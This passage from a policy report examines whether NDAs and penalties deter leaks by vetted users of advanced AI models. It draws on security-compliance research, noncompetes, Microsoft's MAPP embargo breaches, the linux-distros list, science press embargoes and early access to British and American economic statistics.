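AI developers did almost nothing of this kind after the leaks described earlier. A developer that revoked a customer's access for sharing keys could announce this, with or without naming the customer. Other customers would learn that the developer can detect shared keys and acts when it does. But announcing many revocations could also encourage leaking, because it would suggest that leaking is common, and people are more willing to do what they think others are doing.

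### Employees who ignore security rules

Office security researchers study a situation closer to that of a vetted user's staff. They look at why employees share passwords, copy files to their own devices or open accounts they shouldn't, and whether the threat of punishment stops them.

W. Alec Cram, John D'Arcy and Jeffrey Proudfoot (2019) combined the results of 95 papers on compliance with security policies. Employees' attitudes, personal ethics and what they thought colleagues expected of them were among the best predictors of compliance, while punishment was a fairly weak one.

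Simon Trang and Alfred Benedikt Brendel (2019) focused on deterrence and found that sanctions have an effect overall, with a stronger effect on malicious behaviour than on other violations. This makes sense, because someone who plans to steal a file has time to think about the consequences, while someone who lends a colleague a password probably isn't thinking about them. A threat may therefore deter an engineer who means to sell access more easily than one who carelessly pastes a key into a public code repository.

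D'Arcy, Anat Hovav and Dennis Galletta reached a different conclusion from Nagin's. In their 2009 survey of 269 computer users at eight companies, the severity of punishment that employees expected discouraged misuse more than its perceived likelihood did. Office workers may respond to severity because punishment could damage their careers, which is probably less of a concern for the typical burglar.

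However, much of the evidence relies on self-reports, which is a serious weakness. Researchers typically describe an imaginary employee who breaks a rule and ask whether the respondent would do the same, or ask people how well they follow the rules. People who want to look responsible may say both that they fear punishment and that they would never share a password. Their answers would then be correlated even if fear had no effect on their behavior. A company with good logs could get better evidence by showing different teams different warnings and counting actual violations.

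If the results on norms hold up, how a customer introduces the rules to its staff may matter about as much as the penalty. Engineers have a reason to be careful, even if they don't expect to be caught, when they know that a leaked flaw could let someone into a hospital's network and their colleagues take this seriously. Engineers don't sign OpenAI's addendum, so their employer has to explain the risk and make sure staff take it seriously.

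### Clauses that no court would enforce

Penalties can also influence people who are wrong about the law. The best evidence comes from noncompetes, contracts that bar employees from moving to a competitor. Some American states enforce them and others, including California, generally don't.

In a survey of 11,500 American workers, Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara (2020) found that those with noncompetes were less likely to move to a competitor, even in states whose courts would not enforce the contract. Many workers in those states gave the noncompete as an important reason for turning down an offer from a competitor. Workers who thought a lawsuit was likely gave this reason more often.

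In related work, Prescott and Starr found that most workers with an unenforceable noncompete believed it was enforceable. When the researchers told workers what the law was, their beliefs changed, but some still said the noncompete would affect their decision to take another job. They may have felt bound by their signature, or thought that even a lawsuit they would win was worth avoiding.

People also say they obey broad NDAs for reasons beyond what a judge would do. deHaan and colleagues cite a survey in which employees named the cost of litigation, lost severance pay, damage to their reputation and difficulty finding another job. An employer can cause most of these without winning a case. California's STAND Act of 2018 limits secret settlements over sexual assault and harassment. A policy brief from Stanford's Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession (2026) reports that people bound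 to silence in the state described isolation, trouble getting jobs and fear of enforcement.

Remembering an NDA is sometimes enough to make people try to withdraw what they said. The 2022 Glassdoor paper recounts how Pariss Athena talked on a podcast about racism she had experienced at a large technology company, then asked the host to take the episode down when she remembered that she had signed an NDA as an intern there. The paper also quotes an employment lawyer who advises companies to send critical reviewers a copy of their agreement with a strong letter, because this may get the review removed.

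A developer could remind users at each login that the model is confidential and that the company logs every request. For an engineer who signed a long contract two years ago, that short notice might prevent more leaks than a larger penalty on page 30. Sockin and colleagues found that awareness also mattered when the law changed, with news coverage of NDAs accounting for 20% to 30% of the effects they measured on ratings and on hiding job titles.

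If a developer wrote the most frightening clause it could, enforceable or not, the clause would work least well on a customer with its own lawyers, such as a bank. The lawyers would know the penalty rule and tell the bank that a $50 million charge for any leak, however small, is unlikely to survive in court. Engineers and small firms without lawyers are the most likely to believe the number.

An NDA could also keep vetted users from reporting problems. GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report from the US Congress's audit office, notes that workers may not understand the laws that protect them and may stay silent because they fear the consequences. A law review note, *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* (2026), argues that confidentiality agreements harm others even when nobody enforces them.

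An engineer who believes any disclosure will cost $50 million may not tell a regulator that the bank is hiding a breach, or tell the developer that a key leaked by accident. The penalty would deter some people from leaking, but the developer would take longer to learn about the leaks that still happened.

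## What happened when companies broke vulnerability embargoes?

Long before Glasswing, software makers were giving selected companies confidential details of security flaws ahead of the public. The companies accept an embargo, which bars them from publishing or using the information before a set time. Much like vetted AI users, they hold something attackers want and have promised not to pass it on.

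Microsoft runs the best-documented scheme of this kind. It has publicly confirmed one breach, in 2012, and expelled the company responsible. It investigated whether information had leaked before two much larger attacks, in 2021 and 2025, but never announced that anyone had leaked it.

### Why companies hear about flaws early

Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what flaw a patch fixed, then target anyone who hasn't installed it. Makers of antivirus software and similar defences used to make the same comparison to learn what to block, so every month they raced the attackers from the moment Microsoft released its patches.

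Microsoft announced the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) in 2008 to give defenders a head start. An employee explained in Microsoft's *Security through collaboration* that attackers were developing exploits much faster than before. MAPP members receive technical details of each flaw and sometimes proof-of-concept code, a short program that triggers the flaw. The program had 81 members in April 2021, according to a Bloomberg article republished by TechCentral.

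Under the rules in force in July 2026, members in the lowest tier get information six hours before the monthly patches, those in the next tier 24 hours before, and experienced members five days before. In the past, a small invited group that helps Microsoft test its guidance sometimes got information weeks ahead.

Every member signs an NDA and a separate MAPP agreement. Members may not sell attack tools, must show that they can protect Microsoft's data, and must report after each release on how they used the information. Microsoft can suspend or expel a member that doesn't meet these requirements. The published rules don't set a fixed financial penalty for a leak, though the NDA is private. Expulsion would hurt a member's business, because members may advertise their membership and can have protection ready for customers when the patches come out.

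### Hangzhou DPTech, 2012: an established breach

In March 2012 Microsoft patched a critical flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from somewhere else. Proof-of-concept code appeared online within hours. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised part of the code as his own.

Auriemma had given his work to the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to software makers. ZDI denied leaking it, and the code contained markers used by Microsoft's security team, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations*. The leak had therefore come from Microsoft or a MAPP member.

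In early May, Microsoft director Yunsun Wee named the member in *MAPP Update* as Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese security company. Microsoft had removed DPTech from the programme after finding that it had breached its NDA. Wee added that Microsoft had tightened its controls on the information it shared, starting with that month's patches. Nobody outside the two companies knows why DPTech leaked the code, and Microsoft would not discuss what DPTech had told it.

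No lawsuit or payment became public. Microsoft would have struggled to quantify its loss, because the patch was already out when the code appeared and attackers were expected to work out an exploit soon anyway. It would also have had to collect the money in China. Microsoft could expel DPTech without proving a loss or collecting money, but expulsion did not ruin the company, which listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange in 2019.

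### Exchange, 2021: a suspected leak

Around 18 February 2021, Microsoft told MAPP's top tier about a critical flaw in Exchange, its email server software. It released patches on 2 March, but by then hackers had broken into a huge number of Exchange servers, many of them during the last weekend of February. The campaign compromised more than 60,000 systems. Microsoft blamed Hafnium, which it described as a Chinese state-sponsored group.

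Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that Microsoft feared a MAPP member had tipped off the hackers, and that its inquiry focused on at least two Chinese companies. Four members said they had given Microsoft detailed logs of their network activity, in some cases without being asked. Microsoft declined to discuss possible leaks.

The timing is only partly consistent with a leak. The security firm Volexity detected hackers using one of the Exchange flaws in early January, several weeks before the MAPP notice, so the first attackers must have learned of it some other way. A leak could still explain why the attacks grew suddenly in late February.

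Microsoft announced no expulsion over the Exchange attacks. By then, the only Chinese member it had removed besides DPTech was Qihoo 360, which lost its place in 2020 after the US government put it under export controls. Microsoft had named it one of MAPP's top contributors a year earlier. As with SK Telecom and Glasswing, Qihoo 360 lost access without any public finding that it had leaked.

### SharePoint, 2025: another suspected leak

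In May 2025 a Vietnamese researcher, Dinh Ho Anh Khoa, won $100,000 at a hacking contest in Berlin by breaking into SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Microsoft notified MAPP members about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Red Hot Cyber (2025). The first known attacks also came on 7 July, a day before Microsoft released its patches.

Those patches were incomplete, and attackers got past them with variants of the original flaws (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero Day*, 2025). Microsoft finished fixing the flaws only around 21 July. The attacks hit more than 400 organisations, including the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. Microsoft attributed the attacks to three groups based in China, and the Chinese government denied involvement.

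"A leak happened here somewhere," Dustin Childs of ZDI said of the SharePoint attacks (Paganini, 2025, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*). He pointed out that the first MAPP notice goes out two weeks before the patches (SC Media, *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*). He also found it suspicious that the attackers' exploit worked against a patch released a day later. The attackers might have seen how Microsoft planned to block them, but a patch that is too narrow can also miss an exploit by chance.

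If the attackers found the flaws independently and were equally likely to start on any of the roughly 53 days between the contest and the patches, they had a 26% chance (14 ÷ 53) of starting after the first MAPP notice. If a MAPP member tipped them off, they were certain to start after it. On these rough assumptions, the dates multiply the odds of a leak by about four, which justifies an investigation but doesn't prove that anyone leaked.

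People outside MAPP also knew about the flaws. The contest's organisers had the details, and ProPublica reported that Microsoft engineers in China maintained the version of SharePoint that the hackers attacked.

By late July, Microsoft was investigating MAPP as a possible source of a leak, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025). Microsoft has published no result, and no expulsion, lawsuit or damages payment over SharePoint is publicly known. In August, Windows Central (2025) wrote that Microsoft had "evidently" found leaks, and FDD thought that new limits on Chinese members appeared to confirm them. Both inferred this from Microsoft's decision to share less, but a company can sensibly share less without knowing whether anyone has leaked.

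### Sharing less with some members

Microsoft announced those limits on 20 August 2025, after they had taken effect in July. They applied to members in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government, such as China. These members would no longer get proof-of-concept code, only a general written description of each flaw, sent at the same time as the patches.

Microsoft announced no new penalty. Its spokesman David Cuddy said the company already suspended or removed members that broke their contracts, which also forbid taking part in attacks.

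By July 2026 Microsoft had written the restriction into MAPP's membership rules. Applicants must disclose any duty to report vulnerabilities to others, and those with such a duty can join only the lowest tier. They get general information six hours before the patches, which is slightly better than the 2025 arrangement, but still get no proof-of-concept code. Microsoft still listed several Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, as partners in June 2026.

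This approach works even if Microsoft never discovers who leaked. A member that leaks the six-hour notice gives attackers less than 2% of the time they would have gained from a two-week notice, and the attackers would still have to write the exploit themselves. The approach also works when a company is legally required to pass information to its government or has had its network hacked, two cases where a larger penalty would do little.

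The restriction harms members that did nothing wrong and their customers, who may get protection later. Microsoft may also learn less from its Chinese members. Chester Wisniewski, a researcher at the security firm Sophos, told Bloomberg in 2021 that Microsoft also used the programme to its own advantage, and Bloomberg warned that removing members in rival countries would weaken Microsoft's intelligence gathering. The restriction also doesn't stop a bribed engineer at an American or European member from leaking.

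An AI developer could combine this approach with the staged warnings suggested earlier for Glasswing partners, and give a working exploit only to the software's maker.

### The linux-distros list, which has no NDA

Many organisations distribute their own versions of the Linux operating system, and a flaw in shared code affects most of them. The security project Openwall runs a private mailing list, linux-distros, where researchers can warn 20 of these distributors at once, including Red Hat, Debian and Amazon.

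The list's rules, published in Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, limit embargoes to 14 days. Members may share a report only with colleagues who need it to prepare a fix, and may not even hint at it elsewhere. A member that leaks must urgently tell the list and the person who reported the flaw, investigate the leak, and explain how it will prevent another.

The published rules contain no NDA or financial penalty. The list relies on choosing members carefully and on their wish to stay. An applicant needs at least a year's public record of fixing security flaws promptly, and an existing member or a long-standing participant in Openwall's public list has to vouch for one of the applicant's staff. Anyone can join the public discussion of the application.

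An organisation can lose early warnings because of its reputation, even when it has broken no promise. In 2017 the researcher Mathy Vanhoef found a serious flaw in Wi-Fi security and let the makers of OpenBSD, a free operating system, quietly release their fix before the embargo ended. He later regretted this because others might have found the flaw by studying the fix, and he said that OpenBSD would in future be told about flaws closer to the end of an embargo.

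Without contracts, the linux-distros list's rules can be hard to enforce. Solar Designer (2022), who runs the list, wrote in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel* that people had "felt discouraged from enforcing the policy" after a disagreement that February. Solar Designer expected strict enforcement to cause conflict with the Linux kernel's security team and lead to fewer reports.

Solar Designer (2023) reports in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again* that a former member later complained that the 14-day limit led people to share information privately first and tell the list only near the end. AI developers could face a similar problem if harsh terms lead customers to share findings through channels the developers cannot see.

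### Dirty Frag, May 2026

In May 2026, an embargo on the linux-distros list lasted only four hours. Hyunwoo Kim had found two flaws in Linux, together called Dirty Frag, that let an ordinary user take full control of a computer. According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), he reported them privately to the kernel's maintainers on 29 and 30 April and sent patches to a developers' mailing list. On 7 May he gave linux-distros the details and a working exploit, under an embargo due to end on 12 May.

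Someone else published an exploit for one of the flaws the same day. At first nobody knew who that person was, according to The Record's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel hit by second major bug*. Kim consulted the distributors and then released everything, although one of the two flaws still had no patch.

In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, a developer known as SiCk (2026) then said that he had built his exploit from a fix already in Linux's public code. He said he had never seen Kim's report or heard of the embargo. "I cannot break an embargo which I never entered into," he told iTnews (*Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*). SiCk spoke only for his own exploit, but his account is plausible because anyone could read the fix.

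Under Openwall's rules, a flaw normally counts as public once its fix is public, but there are exceptions for some kernel flaws if the fix doesn't look like a security repair. Kim's embargo therefore depended on nobody outside the list recognising what the fix was for, which no contract with the list's members could have ensured.

AI may make such coincidences more common, though SiCk said he had not used it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, told developers that different groups now report the same flaw within days of each other. Another engineer, Jeremy Stanley, was tempted to stop using embargoes for flaws that people find with language models, because he assumed others could easily find them too.

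This also makes leaks harder to prove, because a vetted user can more plausibly say that someone else found the same flaw.

### Meltdown and Spectre, January 2018

In 2017, a much larger group kept two processor flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, secret for about seven months. Google's researchers had discovered these flaws in the design of most modern processors, which could let a malicious program read passwords and other data from a computer's memory. Google told the chip makers in June. Google usually publishes after 90 days, but the companies agreed to wait until 9 January 2018 because the repairs were complicated, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry*.

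The Register, a technology news site, broke the story on 2 January. Google published its own account, *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018), the next day, explaining that press reports and growing speculation had raised the risk of attacks. Some companies were still testing their patches because they had expected to have another week (All About Circuits).

Tom's Hardware calls the early publication a leak, but outsiders also had public evidence. Developers had been making an unusually urgent change to Linux's memory handling, and in late December an AMD engineer explained on a public mailing list why AMD's chips did not need it. That gave readers a good idea of the kind of flaw involved. No company is publicly known to have been penalized.

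The arrangement left out some important organisations. Intel warned some customers, including Chinese technology firms, before it told the US government (Digital Trends, *Intel warned Chinese tech firms of security flaws before telling U.S. government*). Intel contacted the government's computer emergency team only on 3 January, and said it had seen no sign that attackers were using the flaws (MacRumors (2018)). American officials worried that the Chinese government might have learned of the flaws from those firms, but no evidence of that became public.

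The companies had strong reasons to keep quiet even without a penalty. They needed time to repair their own products, and they would need one another's cooperation when the next flaw appeared. Some may have had NDAs with Intel or other suppliers, so the case does not isolate the effect of reputation.

### How many embargoes held?

Unlike broken embargoes, kept ones usually don't get news coverage, so a list of failures is poor evidence of how often embargoes fail. Openwall (2026) publishes figures for the linux-distros list, which is rare. That list and its slightly larger sister list received 139 reports between January and October 2026, all under embargo. The average embargo lasted 8.62 days.

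About five of the 139 (3.6%), including Dirty Frag, became public at least a day before their planned dates. Openwall's figures don't show who was responsible for the others, so 3.6% is not the rate at which members leaked. Members could also have passed on information secretly without affecting the publication date.

Five early publications in about 1,200 embargo days (139 × 8.62) is one every 240 days. If that rate stayed constant, a 14-day embargo would have about a 6% chance of ending early, and a 90-day embargo about a 31% chance (1 − e^(−90/240)). These are rough estimates, since the real rate probably varies with how many people know about the flaw and how interesting it is. Even so, a developer would probably reduce the risk more by shortening an embargo from 90 days to 14 than by doubling the penalty.

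Nobody publishes a similar count for MAPP. Microsoft has released patches more than 200 times since the programme began, and only one established breach and two suspected ones are widely known. Like the record of AI leaks, this record probably misses most of the people who leaked in secret. DPTech's leak was easier to trace because the code was on the open web and contained Microsoft's markers.

It is also hard to tell whether expelling DPTech deterred anyone. Microsoft has announced no other NDA breach by a MAPP member in the 14 years since. The expulsion may have deterred other members, the tighter controls of May 2012 may have worked, or later leakers may have avoided detection better. If the suspicions about 2021 and 2025 are correct, the threat of expulsion failed to prevent the two leaks that did the most harm.

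The NDA may have added little to that threat. Microsoft reserves the right to decide on membership "in its sole discretion", so it could probably have removed DPTech without an NDA. The NDA did make the removal easier to justify, because Microsoft could point to a specific promise that DPTech had broken. It also gave Microsoft a possible claim for damages, though Microsoft is not known to have pursued one.

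Most members of linux-distros seem to keep their promises without an NDA, but they have an unusually strong interest in doing so. A distributor that leaks a flaw endangers its own users before it has a fix ready. A bank that uses Mythos Preview to find flaws in its own software is in a similar position. A security company that learns about flaws in other companies' products has less to lose from a leak, and an engineer who sells details of a flaw may risk only their job.

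## What happened when journalists and officials broke embargoes?

Reporters and government officials also receive valuable information early in return for promising to keep it secret. Reporters who break that promise do so publicly, under the name of a newspaper or website. Officials can tip off traders privately, but economists have looked for signs of such tips in market prices.

### Early papers for science reporters

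Science journals usually let reporters read a paper several days before publication so they have time to understand it and interview the researchers. Many journals do this through EurekAlert!, a website run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the publisher of *Science*. About 12,000 reporters had registered by 2016, according to Valley News.

In return, reporters agree to publish nothing before a date and time the journal chooses. EurekAlert! (2018) lets press officers post a release up to two weeks ahead, though the *Science* journals allow only four days. Reporters usually have to keep the secret for less than a week, compared with the 90 days that software makers often get to fix a flaw.

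The usual penalty for breaking an embargo is losing early access, not paying money. The Council of Science Editors' *Responsibilities to the Media* advises journals to tell the news organisation about the breach, and warns that offenders may lose future access. Under PLOS's *Embargo Policy*, the publisher removes people who break an embargo from its press list for as long as it sees fit.

### The reporter or the whole outlet?

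Some organisations punish only the reporter, while others punish everyone at the outlet. In 2016 EurekAlert! acted only against Philipp Hummel, a reporter who had accidentally published a story early after six years without a breach. It monitored him for 90 days but did not block him, he told The Scientist in *Why I Warned AAAS About the Hack*. That September, while still being monitored, he warned AAAS, which runs EurekAlert!, that someone had hacked the site. He might have been less willing to help if he had been banned.

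The World Health Organization (WHO) was stricter in 2007, when the New York Times broke an embargo on a story about measles deaths. According to Oransky, in *Embargoes, the NY Times, and the WHO*, the WHO took the whole newspaper off its press list for two weeks and asked its staff not to brief any Times reporter on forthcoming stories from the list. EurekAlert! also suspended a whole outlet, the website io9, though NASW (2011), an association of science writers, noted that the two sides later resolved the matter.

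Punishing the outlet gives editors a reason to supervise their staff, much as OpenAI's addendum gives an employer a reason to supervise its engineers, but it also hurts reporters who did nothing wrong. The Science Media Centre, a British press office that briefs reporters on science, decides case by case. It took no action against the science reporters at the London Times after a Scottish editor and a freelancer there broke an embargo.

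The US Census Bureau went further after two "major breaches" within days of each other. It temporarily stopped giving anyone its data early, Romenesko reported in *Census Bureau halts early release of data after two embargo breaches*. As with OpenAI's pause of Sora, reporters who had kept their promises lost access too.

### How often do reporters break embargoes?

Nobody seems to publish both the number of breaches and the number of stories released. In 2002, Physics Today's *Who broke the embargo* reported that science embargoes were broken "several times a year". Columbia Journalism Review's *The Upshot of Embargoes* describes the best record of individual cases since then, a blog that the medical journalist Ivan Oransky started in February 2010.

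Between March 2019 and April 2021, Oransky's *Embargo Watch* described five clear breaches. Reuters, the UK Press Association, the Guardian and an outlet that *Science* did not name each published early, and a Max Planck Institute in Germany posted a press release days too soon. The journals lifted the embargo early in at least four of these cases.

Only one of the five breaches involved *Science*. The journal sends reporters a package of embargoed papers every week, and CASW's *SciPak 101* shows that it was still doing so in December 2026. It would have sent about 110 packages during those two years, so one known breach is a rate of about 0.9% per package. By comparison, 3.6% of reports on the linux-distros list became public early. The comparison is very rough, because Oransky wrote about breaches he noticed and may have missed smaller ones.

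Many breaches are mistakes. *Managing embargo breaks* (Francis, 2019), which draws on 20 years in science communication, describes night editors who published at the right hour in the wrong time zone. Francis wrote that such slips rarely do much harm if the outlet takes the article down quickly.

### Why most reporters wait

A reporter who breaks an embargo is almost certain to be caught, because the early story shows the outlet's name and the time of publication. Rivals also complain. After EurekAlert! penalised The Sun over a story about gas on Mars, a spokeswoman for the association that runs EurekAlert! told Press Gazette (*Sun denies breaking embargo on Mars gas discovery story*) that many other news organisations had been "tremendously inconvenienced". The Sun denied breaking the embargo, but EurekAlert! could penalise it without first convincing a court.

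Reporters also need early access to future papers. A reporter who covers two embargoed papers a week would lose early access to about 26 papers during a 90-day suspension, in exchange for being first with one. The penalty is modest but quick and nearly certain, which fits the evidence that certainty deters people more than severity.

According to Discover, Vincent Kiernan, who wrote his doctoral thesis on embargoes, has argued that they work because reporters fear missing a story their competitors will have. Oransky, quoted by NASW (2016), thought embargoes would lose much of their power if journalists stopped believing they had to cover a study the minute it came out.

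Fear of punishment may matter less than it appears. For *News Embargoes*, Gruber interviewed journalists, academics and public-relations staff in Britain and elsewhere in Europe in 2014. In her own summary, *Journalists still observe news embargoes* (European Journalism Observatory), she reports that breaches are rare even though organisations seldom punish them. She thinks this is because journalists don't want their peers to think they cheated. Interviewees may flatter themselves when they describe their motives, but that would less easily account for the rarity of punishment.

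The WHO suspended the New York Times from receiving its press releases for two weeks, a punishment that other outlets could read about but that had little visible effect. About a week after the WHO imposed the suspension, other outlets broke its embargo on a story about children's medicines, Oransky reported in *WHO media sanctions have little effect*. This is only one case, and the penalty was light for a large newspaper.

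Some outlets also gain more than others from publishing early. A Sunday newspaper that waits for a Monday embargo to lift has to let every daily paper run the story first. The Science Media Centre suggested that the Sunday Times may have put a story from a conference in Rome on its front page precisely because it was under embargo, so that the paper could beat its competitors.

Scientists face a different threat under the Ingelfinger rule, which lets leading journals refuse a paper if its authors have already released the findings elsewhere. Gruber found that scientists, especially in the United States, often avoid reporters altogether for fear of breaking the rule by accident, so it discourages even conversations that it allows. Yet Francis had never known a journal to refuse a paper after an early news story. Like an unenforceable noncompete, the rule seems to influence people who have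 never seen anyone punished under it.

### Why one early story ends the embargo

A reporter who honors an embargo normally loses nothing, because every competitor is waiting too. Once one outlet publishes early, the information is no longer secret and the outlets still waiting lose readers. More outlets then publish, and with each new story the remaining ones lose more by waiting. Journals often lift the embargo at this point, since it now restrains only the reporters who are still honoring it.

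In June 2000, the website NASA Watch reported evidence of water on Mars a little over a week before *Science* was due to publish it. The news reached other small websites within 24 hours, according to Physics World's *Mind the hack*. After two days the BBC and USA Today had it on their homepages, and NASA brought its press conference forward.

An embargo can also end without anyone breaking a promise, because a reporter may learn the same facts elsewhere. In 2021 the American Medical Association published a report on racism a day early after a news outlet ran a story about it. The association had asked the outlet to honour the embargo, but accepted that the outlet had a right to refuse. In 2002, by contrast, the association's journal blacklisted a reporter, Pat Anstett, over a story about a forthcoming study, although Oransky says she had relied on independent reporting, not embargoed material.

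Anthropic's and OpenAI's confidentiality clauses could lose force in a similar way, because they exempt information that others have made public. If one bank published a confidential briefing about a model, the other vetted users could generally discuss its contents. A private leak would not have this effect, because the other users wouldn't know about it.

### Early access to official statistics

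Figures on inflation or retail sales can move currencies and share prices within seconds, so a trader who sees them early can make money. Until 2017, British ministers, their advisers and other officials received many of these figures 24 hours before the public. Rules from 2008 forbade them from sharing the figures or using them for personal gain.

The number of people given early access grew anyway. In *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*, Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022) used freedom-of-information requests to count the people who saw gross domestic product (GDP) figures early. There were 10 or 11 between 2006 and 2009, 39 in 2011, and about 50 from 2015 to 2017. More than 100 people received unemployment data early, according to News Sniffer's copy of the news report *Traders may be exploiting leaked official UK economic data to make money*. The report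 also quotes a 2016 review in which Charlie Bean, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, found "laxity in compliance" with the access rules.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) ended routine early access on 1 July 2017, and the Bank of England did the same later that month. Exceptions remained for people who needed a figure to make a decision in the public interest, such as a few Bank of England staff just before an interest rate decision.

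Kurov and colleagues used data from 2012 to 2019 to test whether this changed trading in futures on the pound-dollar exchange rate. For each release, they measured the surprise, the difference between the published figure and economists' median forecast. If nobody has inside knowledge or a better forecast, the price should not, on average, move in the direction of the surprise before the release. Such a movement is called drift.

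Before the policy change, four ONS releases moved the market, and for three of them (retail sales, consumer prices and industrial production) prices began to drift before the official release. On average, about 42% of the total price movement came during this early drift. For example, when retail sales beat the forecast by a typical amount (one standard deviation), the pound rose by about 0.22%, and 0.10 percentage points of that came before the release.

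After July 2017 the drift fell by about 94%, and the price reaction at release grew by 32%. The economists compared these changes with price movements around two private business surveys that officials had never received early. Prices had not drifted around those surveys before 2017, and the market's reaction to them weakened afterwards, so a general change in how traders responded to British news doesn't explain the result. The economists also didn't find that the 2016 Brexit referendum had changed the drift.

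Leaks are the most natural explanation, because traders who were just unusually good at forecasting the figures would be unlikely to lose that skill on the day officials lost access. But the study includes only 30 months after the change, and it's impossible to tell from prices who leaked or to prove that anyone did. The 42% figure also doesn't mean that 42% of releases leaked, because a small amount of inside information can move a price a lot.

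GDP had about 50 early readers by 2015, yet it was the only market-moving ONS release without significant price drift before publication, so giving many people early access doesn't always produce a detectable leak. For the other releases, the drift became clear only about 30 minutes before publication, although officials had the figures for a day. Traders with a tip might wait because other news could move the price against them in the meantime and because their orders are easier to hide when the market gets busier.

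### Written duties and locked rooms

The British officials were under a duty of secrecy throughout the years when prices drifted. If leaks caused the drift, the duty did not stop them, while removing access stopped nearly all of them. The duty may still have prevented some leaks, but nobody knows how many, because no group of officials received the figures without it.

American agencies and private organisations have handled early access in several ways, so their releases can be compared more closely. In *Price Drift before U.S. Macroeconomic News*, Kurov, Sancetta and colleagues (2017) studied futures on American shares and government bonds from 2008 to 2014. Prices drifted before nine of the 20 releases that moved these markets, and the drift made up about 40% of the price movement on average. They estimated that people trading in the right direction before these releases made about $184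 million in total.

For 13 of the 20 releases, reporters saw the figures early in a locked room, usually for 30 or 60 minutes, and could send nothing out until the release. For three others, the organisations sent reporters the figures electronically and relied on them to keep the figures secret. Relying on a promise alone was associated with roughly twice as much price drift in share futures as the economists' baseline, after they allowed for whether federal security rules applied.

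Three releases are too few to show whether signing an agreement makes a difference, and their results were mixed. The National Association of Realtors only asked reporters not to share its pending home sales figures, and that release had the largest drift of all, at 67% of the movement in share futures. The Conference Board, a business research group, had media outlets sign an agreement, but there was also drift for its consumer confidence index. The Federal Reserve had written agreements with news organisations too, and there was no drift for its industrial production figures.

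Leaks by reporters cannot explain all of the price drift, because prices also drifted before the release of two surveys of purchasing managers that the publisher gave to no reporters in advance. Someone inside the organisation might have leaked them, or traders might have collected similar data themselves. Kurov and colleagues left the cause open. They also noted that the last documented dismissal of an American government employee for leaking such data was in 1986, which could mean that leaks by officials had become very rare or that the government was very bad at catching them.

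Locked rooms did not prevent every breach either. One reporter used a phone that should have been in a storage container, and a news agency accidentally transmitted figures early. The US Department of Labor eventually banned reporters from bringing anything in, and it stopped using locked rooms in 2020.

The price studies influenced policy. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal applied the method to Britain and Germany, and both countries' statistics offices then changed their early-release rules, according to a case study published by REF, the UK's assessment of university research. The case study promotes the work of one of the economists, so it may overstate the studies' influence. British statisticians had been asking for a change since at least 2010.

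### Which one does a leak of AI access resemble?

Reporters and officials both risk losing access to future information if they leak. This threat deters reporters because everyone can see when they break an embargo. But an official who tips off a trader keeps receiving the figures unless someone notices the leak and traces it to that official.

| Breach | Can anyone see it? | Can anyone trace it? | Does the relationship continue? |
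|---|---|---|---|
| A reporter publishes early | Yes, immediately | Yes, to a named outlet | Yes, often with new papers every week |
| An official tips off a trader | Only as a pattern in prices | Rarely, with dozens of possible sources | Yes, until someone catches the official |
| A vetted user shares a key | Only if the developer checks its logs | Usually to an account, and to a person if each has a separate login | Yes, while the model is better than its rivals |
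| An engineer secretly sells a finding | Perhaps only after an attack | Rarely | Until the engineer changes jobs or a rival model catches up |

A vetted user that announces an unpatched flaw under its own name is like a reporter who openly breaks an embargo. Hangzhou DPTech, whose leaked code appeared in public, was also in that position to some extent. The suspected leaks before the Exchange and SharePoint attacks would be more like an official tipping off a trader.

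Sharing a key is easier to detect than an official's private leak but harder to detect than a journalist publishing early. The developer has a record of every request, while a statistics office had no record of its officials' conversations. But the Mythos leak suggests that the record helps only if someone examines it. With better monitoring, a developer could make sharing a key almost as risky as publishing early.

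It can do much less about an engineer who describes a flaw to a buyer in person. That leak resembles the official's tip but is probably harder to detect, because it moves no public price. The engineer also has weaker ties to the developer than a reporter has to a journal, since the engineer's employer holds the account and the engineer may soon leave.

AI developers would find it hard to copy the British reform in full. Ministers lost little by waiting a day for the inflation figures, but a bank can't use a model to fix its software without access to it. A developer could still let fewer people at the bank see findings about other companies' products.

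Developers could also borrow the economists' method. When a programme finds many flaws in widely used software, the developer could share a random selection with partners before a patch is ready and report the rest only to the software's maker. If attackers exploited the shared flaws noticeably more often than the others before the patch, partners would be the likely source. The developer would have to exclude flaws that partners urgently needed to know about, and might need hundreds of cases to see a difference. The result would show whether the developer was sharing findings too widely, but it wouldn't identify the leaker.
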